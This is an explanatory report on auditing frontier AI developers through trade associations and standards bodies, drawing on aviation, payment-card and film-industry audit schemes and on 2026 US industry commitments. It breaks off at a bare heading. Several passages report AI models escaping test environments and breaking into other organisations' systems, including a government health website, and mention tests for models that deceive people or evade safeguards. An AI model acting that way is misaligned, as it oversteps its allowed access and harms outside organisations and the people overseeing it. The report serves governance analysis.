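# Auditing AI developers through trade associations and standards bodies: auditor independence and the handling of competitors' information

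## What is a third-party AI audit, and where do industry bodies come in?

A third-party AI audit is a structured check of an AI developer's claims, systems or practices by an outsider, who compares them with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Financial accounts, food and consumer products have been audited this way for decades, but such audits are far less common in AI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outsiders who assess AI models work from public information and public products, and companies that show them more usually do so under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

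Most of the discussion concerns frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their newest systems are the least understood, and much of what an outsider would need to know about them is confidential. The obvious candidates to organise audits are government agencies, private audit firms and industry bodies, meaning trade associations and standards bodies. An industry body may know the technology well and have its members' cooperation. But it may also depend on its members for funding, and its auditors would hold confidential information from direct competitors. The matter became urgent in late 2026, when six US companies promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors.

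### What counts as an audit

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is assurance, which means giving people who cannot inspect a company themselves a reason to believe that a statement is true or that the company meets a standard. An audit includes verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power was used to train a model, and evaluation, which measures or describes the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it.

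The word "evaluation" causes the most confusion, because AI companies publish many evaluations and few audits. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report such work, treats an evaluation as a test run on the model during an audit. It might be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) or a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people do something. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help with biological weapons. An evaluator could send the model a thousand dangerous requests and count the refusals. An auditor would want that count too, but would also ask whether the tested model was the one on sale, whether the company had left out worse results, and whether anyone acted on the failures.

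*Audit Cards* covers only audits of models, which it distinguishes from audits of a company's governance and of particular applications. Brundage and colleagues want all three audited together, because a test of one component can give a misleading picture of the whole and because a model can do harm inside the company without being sold.

In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find out how it fails. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, traces the practice to cybersecurity and gives its main aim as coverage, a view of the full range of harm a system could do. The paper concedes that the field has no coherent theory yet, which matters to anyone relying on the results. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but an unsuccessful one proves little unless the reader knows how hard the attackers tried and where they looked. Red teaming therefore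 gives an auditor good evidence, but it is not itself an audit.

Certification is an assessor's formal statement that something meets a standard. An audit may lead to a certificate, or only to a long report full of qualifications. The difference has some practical importance for AI because developers constantly change their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose certificates that expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

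A government inspector has the legal power to demand entry or documents, and often to punish, whereas a private auditor normally gets access by contract and can only report. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. For example, *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how the United States might build a system of AI audits, discusses the Food and Drug Administration's premarket review of a medical AI tool as an audit.

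Even real audits vary greatly in how much confidence they give a reader. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show these differences. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public material, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

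### First, second and third parties

Auditors conventionally classify audits by who does the checking. In a first-party audit, a company checks itself. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes how this could work at an AI developer. An internal audit team would review the work of the people who manage risk, look for ways around the company's policies, and report shortcomings to the governing body. Such a team can be quite separate from the people who build the product, but both work for the same company.

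In a second-party audit, a customer checks its supplier, or pays someone else to do it, usually to see whether the supplier has kept to the terms of their contract. *Outsider Oversight* gives the example of a public agency that buys an AI product such as facial recognition and has it checked for bias.

In a third-party audit, the assessor is neither the company nor its customer or supplier. Full audits of this kind are still rare in AI, but third-party testing exists. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

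Papers differ on how to classify the most common case, an outside firm that the developer hires. *Outsider Oversight* counts such a firm as a third party if it is at least ostensibly independent and the company hires it specifically for the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditors' access to AI systems, calls the same firm an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired, including regulators, journalists and non-profit groups. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls contracted evaluation "second-party". When a developer hires a firm and announces a third-party audit, the term may therefore fit only the first of these three definitions.

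It is more useful to keep the older convention, under which a hired audit firm is a third party and its fee is a question about its independence, than to adopt the stricter usage, which excludes paid auditors. The stricter definition would also exclude the accountants who audit listed companies. *FLARE-AI* says that evaluators outside any contract are free from conflicts of interest, are more numerous, cover more ground and can respond quickly when a new problem appears. That all seems right, but these evaluators generally have to work without confidential access. Selling the audit itself does not make a firm a "supplier" in the relevant sense, though selling the same developer computing power or consulting advice would.

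### What an industry body can do

A trade association is an organisation that competing companies fund and govern. One example is the Motion Picture Association, which lobbies for the big Hollywood studios and runs the American film ratings. A standards body writes and maintains technical or procedural standards, and may or may not have companies as members. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards organisations. A self-regulatory organisation goes further than either by setting rules for its members and enforcing them with the industry's money, often under a government supervisor. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) examines brokerage firms and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

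These bodies differ most in the jobs they take on, and there are four that an industry body for AI might do.

An industry body can write the standard used in an audit. Brundage and colleagues stress that writing standards is separate from auditing, because an auditor can hold a company to its own policies, the law or good industry practice. Still, the quality of the standard limits how useful any audit can be. If a company claims only that it thought about safety before a release, an auditor can confirm the claim without the public learning anything useful.

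An industry body can accredit auditors who are competent and impartial, and withdraw accreditation from those who are not. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that the US Congress established in 2002. The board sets standards for audits of public companies and registers, inspects and disciplines the audit firms, but does not audit the companies itself. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the government giving final approval to its standards. They also want a programme to accredit individual auditors.

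An industry body can do the audit itself, with its own staff or with contractors who answer to it. It can also pool the findings, so that one developer learns of a weakness found at three others. Brundage and colleagues argue that without some shared assessment, outsiders can hardly compare companies' safety practices, and a risk common to the whole industry may stay hidden until something fails.

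Few bodies do all of these jobs. ISO writes standards and leaves certification to others, while FINRA both writes rules and examines firms against them. It matters which jobs an industry body takes on, because the problems it raises with auditor independence and competitors' information are more serious for some jobs than for others.

One problem is that the body gets its income, and often its board, from the companies it is supposed to judge. Any auditor paid by the company it audits has this problem to some degree, but it is worse in a small industry. A large audit firm can afford to lose a client. An association of six frontier developers that charges equal fees would lose a sixth of its income if one left, along with some of its claim to speak for the industry. However, careful companies have an interest in catching careless ones, since an accident at one developer could bring public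 anger and new laws on all of them. How far that interest outweighs the pressure from fees is an empirical question.

The other problem is confidentiality. A serious audit may require access to a model's internals, its training process, the company's allocation of computing power, its governance records and its staff. Some of this is competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public information that would help a rival predict or match a company's commercial decisions. A body that audits several developers would hold such information about all of them. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors who work with several companies can spread good practices and effective safeguards between them. That is probably true, but the same auditors may also know when each developer plans to release its next model.

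Writing a standard requires little confidential information, but it gives an industry body's members a great deal of influence over how demanding the standard will be. Accreditation is similar, because whoever chooses the auditors can favour lenient ones. The audit itself exposes the most confidential material. Pooling information requires less detail from each company, but it is designed to share information between competitors. An industry body cannot solve the confidentiality problem simply by showing its auditors less, because they would then have to take more on the company's word.

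### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. The chief executives Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (the chip maker Nvidia) signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Three of the signing companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants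 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the single page of commitments, in which each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". First, the company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that the models do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, the company has to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

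The clause on outsiders is loosely worded. "Auditor or evaluator" would allow a firm that only tests models, which is not an audit in the sense above. "As intended" means that controls are judged against the company's own intentions, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed. The text also does not define independence, as critics have complained. It creates neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six companies could hire six firms to do different things.

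None of this is legally binding. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with an order from the previous June, in which the president set up a voluntary scheme for the government itself to examine frontier models before release. Zuckerberg nonetheless called the Accord a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology, in a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The signatories left open the possibility that lawmakers might one day turn the commitments into law.

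Industry bodies come in because the companies also promise in the document to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Three of the six are already planning their own standards body. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders go further and establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy.

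The Accord contained no deadlines, but the task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December 2026, and the White House published them that evening. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The last commitment is weaker. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same January date to review its compliance, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Musk's company appears in the December list as SpaceX.

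The auditors are thus due a month before the minimum standards they might audit against. That need not be a mistake, since an auditor can use the time to prepare and perhaps press for better standards. The change in the auditor's role is more troubling. In September, the outside auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked. Under the December statement, the internal team and the auditor "monitor model safety", which sounds more like helping to run the controls than judging them. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had reported anything.

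## How can an industry body organise an audit of its members?

The White House Accord leaves each company to make its own arrangements with an auditor. An industry body that audited all six would need a single procedure that sets out who decides each step and who sees the evidence. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, publishes such a procedure for its Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in the *IOSA Program Manual* (2024). The manual covers almost every step that an AI audit would need, so it is a useful guide.

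### The steps of an audit

An industry body starts by setting the audit's criteria. Task forces of airline safety experts drafted the first IOSA standards in 2002 and 2003, and IATA chose their members so that no region, alliance or organisation would dominate. Airlines know the criteria in advance and can prepare for them. An AI body would have to be more careful about what it discloses, because a developer that knew the exact test requests could train its model to refuse those and little else. The body could publish the requirement and keep the test questions secret. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the ones a company has picked.

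The next decision is which parts of the company the audit covers. An airline can ask IATA to leave out a particular route, and IATA decides whether to allow it. IATA does not let airlines leave out aircraft that cannot meet the standard. Without a rule like this, a company could keep its weakest product out of the audit and still advertise the result.

IATA then appoints the team, taking possible conflicts of interest into account, and gives the airline the auditors' names. It plans at least 30 auditor-days for a single airline, which makes it harder for either side to save money by hurrying.

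The airline must give the audit team unhindered access to its premises and staff. If it obstructs the auditors or puts obvious pressure on them, IATA can end the audit. Access is harder to arrange at an AI developer, where some material could do great damage if it leaked. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the team, at the company's offices, or having an AI system summarise material that no outsider should read directly.

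During fieldwork, the auditors gather evidence on whether people follow the written procedures. IOSA auditors interview managers and ordinary staff. They must also watch certain operations, so IATA schedules the visit for a week when the airline is flying. At an AI developer, an auditor might read the policy on dangerous test results, then pick a real result and trace who heard about it and what they did.

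When the auditors think the airline has fallen short of a standard, they draft a finding, which must cite the standard and rest on factual evidence. They discuss it with the airline during the visit, try to reach agreement, and provide a summary at or just after the closing meeting. Normally only the airline and IATA's people see the findings at this stage.

The auditee also needs a chance to correct factual errors. An auditor might, for example, have tested an outdated version of a safety filter. But this is also when a company can most easily water down a report. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct facts without undue influence over the conclusions. One way is to accept only written comments with evidence attached, leave the decision to the auditor, and let a reviewer outside the audit team see every change. IATA has a quality assurance programme,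 run separately from audit management, that checks selected reports for accuracy and consistency.

The final report may need more than one version. Brundage and colleagues would give the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, the full text, and the public a summary or a redacted copy.

The company then has to fix the problems the audit found. An airline analyses the root cause of each finding and proposes a remedy, and IATA and the airline have 45 days to agree on the plan. A new applicant must fix everything within 12 months, while an airline already on IATA's registry must finish before its registration expires, with limited extensions. IATA checks evidence of each fix before it closes the finding.

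IOSA registration lasts two years. During that time, the airline must report accidents, regulatory sanctions and major changes within 30 days, and IATA can order an extra audit. A two-year cycle would be too slow for AI developers, whose systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose additional reviews whenever a company releases a new model or has a serious incident.

### Four designs

An industry body can choose very different people to carry out these steps. The simplest arrangement is to use its own inspectors, which lets it control their training and methods and compare one member with another. Its inspectors also learn from each visit what to look for on the next. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a self-regulatory organisation for AI that could work like this. Thomas argues that a body that relies on outside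 auditors has to run its own tests to find out whether the auditors' tests are any good, and so duplicates much of the work. However, using its own inspectors does not ease the problems of fees and confidentiality.

Members can instead lend employees to review one another, as nuclear operators do. These reviewers know the work better than almost any outsider, and they bring useful lessons back to their employers. In AI, however, those employers compete directly with the company under review. The reviewers may also go easy on a company whose staff will be reviewing theirs next year. Peer review is therefore hard to recommend for anything confidential. Thomas suggests a safer use of the same expertise, in which developers lend research and safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules.

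Third, the body could approve independent firms and let each company hire one. This spreads confidential information across several firms, and the supply of auditors can grow with demand. But a company can choose the firm it expects to be most lenient, and the firm will want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues would use standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping around. The body could also choose the firm and leave the company to pay. IATA planned to assign audit firms to airlines in this way during a recent transition (*Risk-based IOSA FAQs*, 2023).

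Finally, the industry body can write the standard and leave the auditing to others, as ISO does. Separate certifiers audit companies against the standard, and an accreditation body approves the certifiers. This arrangement protects companies' secrets best, because the industry body never needs to see their evidence. However, the findings stay with the certifiers, so the industry body may learn very little about whether its standard works. Each of the three organisations can also plausibly blame the others for a bad audit.

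### The airlines' safety audit

IOSA has moved from outside firms to auditors whom IATA engages directly. Accredited audit organisations used to do most of the work, but IATA planned to phase them out by the end of 2024, and under its current manual only IATA conducts audits. IATA's *Risk-Based IOSA Executive Brief* lists greater consistency among auditors as a benefit of the change. Early audits under the new system produced more findings, which IATA thinks may reflect better methods rather than less careful airlines. IATA began testing the most important standards in greater depth at the same time, so it is unclear how much difference engaging auditors directly made.

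The audited airline owns the final report once IATA issues it. IATA keeps a copy but cannot show it to another airline or a regulator without the owner's permission. Other airlines must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, and IATA refuses access to anyone who might be legally obliged to make the report public. However, an airline can give a copy directly to its own regulator where the law requires it.

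Although these rules are very restrictive, airlines do use the shared reports. Airlines that sell seats on one another's flights need to know whether their partners are safe, and reading a shared report is cheaper than sending inspectors. IATA estimates that sharing has prevented more than 6,400 redundant audits. Under the manual, an airline that relies on someone else's report has the same responsibilities as if it had done the audit itself, so it has good reason to read the report carefully. The public can see only the registry of airlines that have passed, with notes on matters such as suspensions and unfinished repairs.

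An airline that does not fix its findings in time stays off the registry or loses its place on it. If an airline disputes its removal, IATA must leave it on the registry, with a note, until the dispute is over. IATA members face a greater penalty because they made the audit a condition of membership in 2006, and an airline that missed one of the deadlines lost its membership 90 days later, according to IATA (2009). Non-members can also take part, and IATA counted 102 of them among the 440 airlines on the registry in December 2024.

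### Are audited airlines safer?

Airlines on the registry have fewer accidents. In 2025 they had 0.98 per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines (IATA, 2026). IATA (2023) also reported a gap for the period since 2005, with rates of 1.40 for registered airlines and 3.49 for the rest.

This does not show that the audits prevented accidents, because the two groups of airlines differ in other ways. An airline can join the registry only after fixing every finding, so the registry leaves out some badly run airlines. According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), registered airlines also fly largely jets, while the others fly mainly turboprops, which had about four times the accident rate of jets in 2025.

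Aircraft type cannot explain the whole difference in accident rates. Among turboprops alone, IATA's members, all of which must be on the registry, had 1.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 4.08 for all airlines. But members may also have more money, use better airports or answer to stricter national regulators. Location seems to matter, since the accident rate for all aircraft was 7.86 among African airlines and 0.16 among North Asian airlines.

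Figures for a single year are also noisy, because there were only 51 accidents worldwide in 2025. IATA's measure of the risk of death on board for unregistered airlines rose from 0.00 in 2024 to 0.45 in 2025, so the same comparison in 2024 would have made them look safer than registered airlines.

Comparing the same airlines before and after their first audit would be more informative. The 2006 decision could help, because it required audits of existing members that might not have volunteered. Even if the audits made no airline safer, the registry could still help an airline choose a safe partner. But a government that wants audits to make AI developers safer needs evidence that audits change behaviour.

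### Payment cards and films

The major card brands founded the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council, which writes the rules that shops and other businesses must follow to protect card data. A business that needs an assessment hires a firm from the Council's list of approved firms. The Council's *Qualification Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) requires a new firm to have at least a year of relevant experience or three separate audits. The firm's assessors need credentials in both security and auditing, and must take annual training and pass the exams.

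The Council forbids a firm to assess any company that it controls or has invested in. But a firm may assess a customer that uses the firm's own security products if it says so in the report. It may also recommend more of its products as a remedy if it mentions alternatives from other suppliers.

The assessor must write the report on a standard template for submission to the card brands or the acquirer, the bank that handles the business's card payments. Who owns the report therefore matters less than it does for airlines, since a business that withheld it could not use it to show its bank that it complied. The Council does not decide who needs an assessment. In a sister programme for PIN security, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualified PIN Assessor Qualification Requirements* (2019) leaves that decision to the card brands, payment networks and acquirers. They also decide what happens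 to a business that fails, generally through their contracts.

The PCI Security Standards Council's own power is over the assessors. In August 2011 it revoked the assessor status of a firm called CSO, which had not corrected deficiencies in its work to the Council's satisfaction, according to the security news site Dark Reading. The Council's *QSA Remediation Statement* lists eight principles for assessors. The first is to uphold the best interest of the client, which seems an odd duty to put first because the client's bank also relies on the report.

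The Motion Picture Association's Trusted Partner Network organises security assessments of companies that handle unreleased films, such as visual effects and dubbing studios. The company completes a questionnaire based on the association's security guidelines and can then hire an assessor from the network's approved list. The company controls which film studios may read the detailed results. The assessment has no pass mark, so each film studio looks at the weaknesses that remain and decides whether to send the company its film. A company with a bad result can therefore lose work.

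These audits mainly cover companies other than the card brands and film studios, which bear losses when a shop loses card numbers or an effects company leaks a film and so have good reason to want strict assessors. IATA's members undergo the audits themselves, but they also use the results to choose partners. Frontier developers would be audited too, but would have much less everyday use for one another's reports. An AI body that copied any of these programmes would need other readers who demand strict audits, perhaps insurers, government buyers and large customers.

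### One audit, done two ways

Suppose a developer claims that its filters block requests for help with biological weapons no matter how customers access the model, but the filters don't check very long documents in a version it rushed out for large businesses.

If an industry body audits members with its own staff, the body sets the scope. For example, if a developer asked to exclude the business version of its product because it was still a trial, the body could refuse on the grounds that its rules cover every version on sale. In-house inspectors are effective because they can use what they learned from auditing other members. An inspector who had found a gap involving long documents at a rival would know to check for it first. But the inspector would then be using one member's confidential information to examine another, and even the choice of questions might tell the developer's engineers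 something about the rival. Strict information barriers would prevent this, but they might also prevent the inspector from finding the gap.

The developer corrects one detail, the length at which the filters stop working, but the finding stands. The developer then misses the repair deadline, and the body must decide whether to expel a member that provides a sixth of its budget. If every member has a seat on the board, the developer shares that decision with five competitors who would gain from its embarrassment.

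Suppose the developer can hire any firm on an approved list, and it approaches three. Two insist on testing every version, but the third offers to test only the main consumer product for less money, which the body's rules allow. The developer hires the third firm, which accurately reports that the filters work on that product. The developer can then advertise a clean audit even though the gap remains.

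Either of the other firms might well have found the flaw, though one with no experience of the rival would have had less idea where to look. The firm's report would have gone first to the developer, and the industry body might never have seen it. If the developer then failed to fix the flaw, it would have had to answer only to someone who had demanded the report, such as an insurer. The body could review a sample of the lenient firm's work, notice the narrow scope and remove the firm from its list, but by then the business version might have been on sale for a year. The body could avoid much of this by setting a minimum scope and choosing the firm itself. Developers would probably resist, since they would lose most of the control that makes hiring their own auditor attractive.

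## Which bodies audit AI developers, or plan to?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would be the closest thing yet to an industry body that oversees audits of frontier developers. For now, outside scrutiny comes mainly from government institutes and small research organisations that each company chooses. Other groups write rules for this work or share information about dangers, but none of them has as much power over developers as IATA has over airlines.

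### From a federal watchdog to an industry plan

The Authority grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called for a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation. AI companies would pay most of its costs, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

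The body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scores above certain thresholds as a frontier model. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. If the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret.

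Most of what Hassabis proposes is evaluation rather than auditing. He would encourage frontier developers to vet key staff and maintain strong cybersecurity, but he describes no procedure for checking that they do. Third-party auditors would help with the tests and with new benchmarks.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day or so, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei liked the direction but not the design. In June he had argued for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

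The Trump administration was considering a plan similar to Hassabis's. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal. Developers had reason to welcome it, because federal intervention had become unpredictable. In June, new export controls had led Anthropic to disable its two best models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request. But it was unclear who would fund the regulator or what it would test.

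The federal plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), puts more weight on public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

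By then the three companies were already talking. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the work had been under way for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to set up the body on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December.

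### What the Authority would do

The Authority would write standards and accredit auditors. According to 李, it would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set up qualifications for audit firms and individual auditors. It would also work out what developers' existing voluntary promises require in practice. An auditor can do little with a promise to "test responsibly" until somebody decides what would count as breaking it.

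A recent case in Australia shows the need for incident rules. An OpenAI model broke into a government health statistics website in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Even a simple rule that set a deadline and named a recipient would have helped.

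Auditors' qualifications matter because a bad tester can cause harm as well as miss it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that during a cybersecurity test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a configuration error by an outside company, Irregular, gave the model internet access. The model then breached another company's systems. An accreditation scheme could require testers to show that they can contain the models they test. However, the six companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, so the Authority will probably come too late to vet the first ones.

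The companies have not settled whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing. 李 reports that some members of the group planning the Authority doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want to add to them. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026) mentions the same doubts about CAISI's funding and technical capacity.

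There is a decent argument for the Authority running its own tests. Developers can afford salaries and computing power that a government office may struggle to match, and with its own testers the Authority could tell whether the auditors it accredits are competent. But it would then need access to several rivals' unreleased models. It would also compete for work with the firms it accredits, and a developer that had passed its tests might see little reason to pay for a deeper audit. It seems wiser to begin with standards and accreditation, and to add testing only once someone outside the industry supervises the Authority. Meanwhile, the companies could give CAISI better access.

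The leadership is also undecided. The planning group has discussed Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the head of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not approached everyone on its list when the names became public. Barnes and Christiano are obvious choices on expertise, but both have ties to OpenAI, whose models METR assesses. Few people understand these systems well, so it may be hard to find advisers without such ties.

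### Should the industry run it?

The best reason to involve developers is probably their expertise, since much of the knowledge needed to test frontier models exists only inside the companies that build them. Developers also have the money, and a private body can revise its rules without waiting for Congress. Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every three months, and few legislatures could act that often.

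Another attraction is distance from politicians. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. A president who can switch off a model because it is dangerous might also switch one off because its maker is out of favour. But a body can be independent of the White House without answering to three developers, so this argument supports independence from both.

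The other reasons also support having developers contribute people and money, but not putting them in charge. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members. The AI companies based their plan on FINRA but left out a government supervisor like FINRA's, and, as Stan notes, they have not set out the Authority's enforcement powers. If the Authority wrote a weak standard, no one could overrule it, and a member that disliked a strict standard could leave. The record of financial self-regulation is somewhat worrying even where a supervisor exists.

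In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer outside the group, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who gets to write them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

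A safety standard can shut out competitors without anyone intending it. Suppose the Authority required every developer to run a month of tests that cost $20 million. Google could easily afford this, but a small company might give up on frontier models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the big labs' safety concerns are genuine, but that the labs also face a commercial threat from cheaper rivals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

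Cohere has its own commercial reasons to object, and because the Authority has published no standards, the charge concerns what it might do. The companies could answer much of it by publishing drafts, inviting comments from rivals and explaining why each costly requirement is necessary. Requesting special treatment under competition law would increase suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. US officials doubt that safety work needs one, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

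The treatment of open-weight models is a more concrete problem. The Authority's first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-model developers, although it could include them later if their models became capable enough. These developers would avoid the expense of the tests, but they might have no say while three companies that mainly sell access to closed models write the rules. Hassabis had wanted open-source representatives on the board.

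This could produce standards that do not fit open models. A closed developer can watch for dangerous requests, block a customer and fix a faulty filter quickly. None of that works once people have downloaded a model, because they can remove the filters and the developer cannot recall it. An open model therefore needs more thorough testing before release. Its developer could not meet a standard that focused on monitoring customers, and such a standard would miss the main danger.

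Chinese developers are even harder to include. Hassabis wanted the tests to apply to frontier models from any country, but did not explain how a body based in the United States would make Chinese companies submit their models. A federal regulator, unlike a private association, could have barred an untested model from the American market, although a ban would have limited effect on a model that anyone can download.

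### Who should pay for what

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the most useful design advice. It is by Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency; Elham Tabassi, former chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute; and Kat Duffy. They wrote it in July, when a federally supervised body still looked likely, but their main recommendation matters more without federal supervision.

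One proposal would split the work among three organisations with separate budgets. The first would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and would take no money from AI companies. The second would build shared testing equipment, which companies could pay for through an engineering group such as MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The third would evaluate models.

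The plan for the Authority is nearly the opposite, since developers would fund the body that writes the standards. Changing this should be fairly inexpensive, because writing a standard mostly requires people, not the huge amounts of computing power needed to test frontier models. A government or a few foundations could pay for it. A developer could then no longer threaten to withdraw its funding over a requirement it disliked. The industry would still have some influence, because the people who write the specifications will need to ask developers what is feasible, and some will hope to work for them one day.

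Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also worry about access. Developers currently decide for each release what outsiders may see, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, so even an evaluator with independent funding can examine only what a company agrees to show. The Authority could help by making access a condition of membership, as IATA does with its audits, but that works only if companies badly want to be members.

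Even with full access, evaluators would lack a settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks become too easy, and published results often omit their uncertainty. Accreditation could therefore give an impression of rigour that the methods do not yet justify.

A body that held unreleased models from every leading lab would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. FINRA's experience offers little guidance, because its examinations of stockbrokers have never produced national security secrets. This is another reason to hesitate before giving the Authority a testing role. The three experts also doubt that allies in Europe and Asia would accept an American, industry-funded body as a judge of international standards.

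### The Frontier Model Forum

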